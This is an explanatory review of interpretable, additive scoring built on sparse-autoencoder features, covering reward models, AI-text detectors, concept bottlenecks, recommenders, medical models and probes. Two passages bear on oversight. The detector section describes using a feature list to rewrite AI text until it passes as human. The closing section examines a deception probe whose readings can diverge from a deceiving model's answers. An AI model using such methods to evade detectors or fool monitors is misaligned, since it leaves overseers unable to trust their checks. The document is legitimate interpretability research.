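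Some of the labels seem imprecise. A feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, as one would hope, and one labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. But the texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a standard closing line inviting further questions, so someone who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward polite endings.

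Zhang and colleagues tested whether editing a weight can change the model's preferences. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers on another benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the good answers to RewardBench 2's safety questions rose, while the distribution of rewards for all other answers hardly changed. Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a weight has no effect on an answer that does not activate the feature. The comparison group also mixed bad answers to safety questions with every answer to other questions, so higher rewards for the bad safety answers could easily go unnoticed. An overseer would want to know how often the edited model scores the safe answer above the unsafe one, which a shift in the distribution of rewards does not show.

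The features may also change meaning during training. Freezing the SAE fixes how it converts the activity below it into features, but training can still change what that activity represents. Suppose a feature at first responds only to harmful advice, and the harmful answers in the preference data tend to be short. Training could change the lower layers so that harmless short answers also activate the feature. Zhang and colleagues write their labels after training, so each label at least refers to the finished model. However, the SAE learned its features from the original network, and nothing in the later training rewards keeping each feature to one meaning. Benchmark scores may not reveal the change, since a feature with two meanings may predict preferences just as well. A better test would compare the texts that activate each feature before and after training.

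### Correcting a known bias

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from known faults in reward models, which tend to favour long, confident or flattering answers even when those answers are wrong. Many reward models end in a weighted sum of unnamed internal numbers. BiasReducer edits only the weights in this sum.

It first trains a small SAE-style network in which certain features stand for named traits. For length, the training signal comes from word counts and from pairs of rewrites that lengthen or shorten the same answer. The method then estimates the direction c in the reward model's internal numbers that goes with length, and removes some of the weight along it:

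w′ = w − λ · (w·c / c·c) · c

With λ = 1, the new weights are perpendicular to c, so moving an answer's internal numbers along c no longer changes its reward. For each trait, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

Combining edits for several traits raised five reward models' average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark focused on such biases, from 52.5% to 60.8%. A method that retrains the model gained about half as much. On pairs where style conflicts with people's preferences, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%. Guessing would give 50%, so the edits seem to have removed a misleading preference without giving the models a better way to judge these answers.

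The rewrites test a feature's meaning more directly than a label from GPT-4o does, because they change the trait and as little else as possible. But the reward is still a sum over unnamed numbers, so an overseer cannot read it to find a bias that nobody has listed. SAE features may help find such biases, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to find brittle cues that flip a model's preference when the meaning of the answers stays the same.

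### A readable detector of AI-written text

Schools, journals and employers use detectors of AI-written text, and people whose writing is flagged have good reason to ask why. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, presents a detector whose decisions can be explained in words.

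Dugan and colleagues took sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from four layers of Gemma 2, a small language model, with 16,384 features per layer. For each feature, another language model read snippets from 10 documents and wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then received only the description and snippets from 50 documents, and predicted how strongly each snippet would activate the feature. They kept a feature only if the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations was at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. A logistic regression then multiplies each remaining feature's highest activation in the document by that feature's weight and adds up the results.

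The table gives the AUROC on texts like those used in training and on two collections meant to test whether the detectors generalise, the COLING test set and RAID.

| Detector | Like training data | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned as a neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Sum of features from that neural detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Sum of features from ordinary Gemma 2, with fine-tuned SAEs | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
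| Sum of features from ordinary Gemma 2, with standard SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Sum of grammar and punctuation features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

On familiar data, the additive detector with fine-tuned SAEs put 3.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.2% for the neural detector. On the COLING test set, the additive detector did better, with 4.7% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 14.4% for the neural one. When each detector is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the human texts in that set, the additive detector catches 89% of the AI texts and the neural one catches 53%. The additive score clearly generalised better than the black box here, although wrongly flagging 5% of human texts would be far too many for a school.

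The best readable detector uses features from ordinary Gemma 2, so it does not explain the neural detector's decisions. A university that wanted to know why its neural detector had flagged a student would need features from that detector, and the additive score built on those features also generalised poorly. Such a score is also a new classifier that may disagree with the neural detector.

An accused person may also find no single decisive reason to dispute. For one peer review written by GPT-4o, the features pointing to AI added 2.22 to the log-odds, those pointing to a human subtracted 0.18 and the intercept subtracted 0.51, giving a probability of 82%. The largest term, for "innovative" and similar words, contributed 0.27, and without it the probability would still have been 78%. On the general texts, about 100 terms were active in a typical document.

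### Faults in the text detector's data

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on peer reviews of machine-learning papers. All were almost perfect, even the one based on grammar and punctuation, so the researchers suspected a shortcut in the data. The features showed what the detectors were using.

| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
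| Opening square bracket in a list or string | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

The colons may partly result from how the data was prepared. When a review had several fields, the researchers' script gave each field a bold heading without a colon, so human reviews could easily end up with almost no colons. A detector that relies on colons could fail on reviews formatted differently.

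On general texts, the strongest sign of AI in one version was the kind of phrase chatbots use to decline personal questions. One of the strongest signs of a human was "URL_0", a placeholder for a web address. People do not normally type this, so the detector had probably learned how someone had cleaned the data. The version with standard SAEs relied more on topic, for example treating software licences as evidence of AI. An auditor could spot these faults by reading a list of the features and set their weights to zero, though other features might still carry the same information.

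Dugan and colleagues are less sure that detectors should always ignore formatting. If AI systems consistently use a certain format across many settings, that format is useful evidence of who wrote the text. Whether to count it depends on where people will use the detector.

The same list can help people evade detection. When Dugan and colleagues gave it to a language model and allowed up to three rounds of rewriting, 22% to 97% of AI-written peer reviews passed as human, depending on the version of the detector. Simply asking the language model to make a text sound more human worked at most 8.7% of the time.

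### How far to trust a feature's label

If a feature's label is right, removing what it describes from a text should change the score by about the feature's contribution. Dugan and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. For the version that did best on the COLING test set, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.54 on general texts and 0.80 on peer reviews, and the direction of the changes agreed for 81% and 92% of features, respectively. Wrong labels may not explain all of the mismatch, because the rewrites also altered other features.

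The labels also tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" will pass the test perfectly but be wrong for other texts. In an informal check, about half of the labels they examined were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a problem with a common way of grading labels, in which a language model reads a label and some snippets with marked words, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. In stored tests of 500 features of GPT-2, an early language model, on Neuronpedia, a public site for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the number of marked words often gave away the answer, because real examples had 1.9 on average and false examples had 3.6. A rule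 that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the false examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. On another 500 features, a rule that was not given the number in advance reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. But Chen did not find that the language models were using this shortcut, or that published rankings of features were wrong. In a fairer test, one grader used the labels to predict how strongly each word would activate a feature. The correlation between its predictions and the actual activations was 0.331, and fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels therefore carry some information about what activates a feature, but far from all of it. Chen recommends reporting each score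 next to the best score a rule can get without reading the label. Dugan and colleagues' test also highlights words in its snippets, so it might contain a similar shortcut, but Chen did not examine it.

### Concepts named before training

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the features mean before training, so they don't have to label them afterwards. The model first predicts these concepts, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and then predicts the outcome from them alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. If the second step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution to that sum is exact.

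The concepts can still leak other information. Suppose "bone spurs" has a weight of 5, and two X-rays from different hospitals show identical spurs. If the network outputs 0.8 for one and 0.9 for the other because it detects which hospital each came from, the second patient's log-odds are 0.5 higher, and the chart shows the whole difference under bone spurs. Rounding each concept to yes or no would remove the leak in this example, but would also lose real differences in how clearly the spurs show.

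A fixed list of concepts also leaves things out, and some generative models add an unnamed channel to carry the rest. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, used this approach for a whole language model, Steerling-8B. An automated system sorted more than 1 trillion tokens of training text into over 33,000 concepts. The language model learned these concepts along with language, and its score for each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a residual:

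score(token) = Σ contribution(concept, token) + residual(token)

If the named concepts contribute 4 points and the residual 2, the sum of 6 is exact, but no named concept accounts for a third of it. Madsen and colleagues therefore want developers to report how much of each prediction the named concepts cover. They also acknowledge that their method does not make the rest of the network understandable. It can show that "football" raised the score of the word "goal", but not how the network detected that the text was about football.

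Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amount of training differs, this comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. A better test compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues also found that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. If this continues, requiring models to use named concepts would reduce performance little even at large scale, provided that the automated labels are accurate.

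### Recommendations as sums of features

*The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reuses a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 labelled features to describe the products in a recommendation system. Each product is assigned a fixed number of features, usually 4, 8 or 16. A network reads a customer's purchase history and predicts the features of the next product. A product's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its features and a measure of whether their relative strengths match the prediction.

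The difference between two products' scores then splits exactly into feature terms. In one case, a box of LEGO bricks scored 0.2897 higher than a set of toy construction accessories. The features' log-probabilities contributed +0.2993 to this difference, and their strengths contributed −0.0096.

The individual terms are harder to interpret than this suggests. A log-probability is never positive, so before the strength term is added, even a feature to which the network assigns a high probability lowers the score. Suppose the network gives the LEGO box's first feature a probability of 30% and the other product's first feature 20%. Their log-probabilities are −1.20 and −1.61, a difference of 0.41 in LEGO's favour. But when the features are listed separately, the LEGO feature appears as −1.20, as though it counted against the box. In versions that predict the features in sequence, each probability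 also depends on the features before it, so a different order would divide the credit differently.

Luo and colleagues checked a feature labelled as ammunition and weapons. Of the 78 sports products whose four listed features included this one, 77 matched a set of hunting and shooting terms, compared with about one in eight products overall. The label is clearly informative, but checking one feature is little evidence about the other 24,575. The system had the best result in 9 of 12 comparisons with other recommenders. On toys, its first ten suggestions included the customer's next purchase 6.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the closest competitor.

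### Two medical hybrids

Operating-room data already have named features, so a hybrid can use a neural network for a different purpose. Cui, Fritz and colleagues (2019), in *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support*, separate what doctors can change during surgery, such as blood pressure and drug doses, from what is fixed, such as age and existing illnesses. Each changeable feature has its own curve, and a neural network uses the fixed features to set the weight of each curve and the intercept:

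log-odds = w₀(patient) + w₁(patient)·f₁(x₁) + w₂(patient)·f₂(x₂) + …

Google's ranking GAM uses context in a similar way. Suppose a high heart rate has a curve value of +0.3. The model might give heart rate a weight of 1 for a healthy patient and 2.5 for a very ill one, so it would contribute 0.3 to the first patient's score and 0.75 to the second's. Here the features have clear meanings, but the weights are opaque. A doctor can see that heart rate matters more for the second patient, but not which illness made the difference. The formula also allows negative weights, which would turn a curve upside down.

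The model predicted kidney injury after surgery with an AUROC of 0.824 on records from one hospital in St Louis. A random forest reached 0.820, an additive model made of boosted trees 0.803, logistic regression 0.794 and an ordinary deep network 0.787. Its lead over the random forest is well within the margin of error. For respiratory failure, both had an AUROC of 0.718.

Cui and colleagues warn doctors against treating the curves as instructions. Risk rises steeply when a patient's maximum heart rate goes from 100 to 110 beats per minute, but the cause may be dehydration, which a drug that slows the heart would not cure. The curve for phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure, shows risk falling as the dose increases from zero. This may be partly because patients in serious trouble went straight to a stronger drug and received little or no phenylephrine.

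AsymMirai is a simplified version of the breast-cancer risk network Mirai. It keeps the layers that turn mammograms into learned features, and bases its score on how much those features differ between the left and right breasts. A radiologist can see where the difference is, but the features have no names, so the radiologist still has to judge what about the tissue caused it.

### Additive copies of a black box

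All these hybrids produce the score that people use, so editing a term changes the decision. Distill-and-Compare, which Tan, Caruana and colleagues published in 2018, instead audits a black box that stays in use. The auditor trains one additive model to imitate the black box's scores and a second to predict the actual outcomes from the same features. For example, if the first model's curve for age is much steeper than the second's, the black box may be giving age too much weight.

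The method is useful when an outsider has only a list of cases and scores. However, the curves are exact only for the copy, and the original may work differently, as with ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS. An auditor also can't use the copy to correct the deployed system, because deleting one of the copy's terms doesn't change the system's decisions.

Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, used, for example, to tell whether a statement is true. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a language model that was instructed to deceive when answering "True" or "False". They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

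Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The features that mattered mainly to the probe had a larger effect on the probe's reading. An overseer who removed them to stop the deception could therefore see the monitor's reading change a lot and the model's answers change much less.
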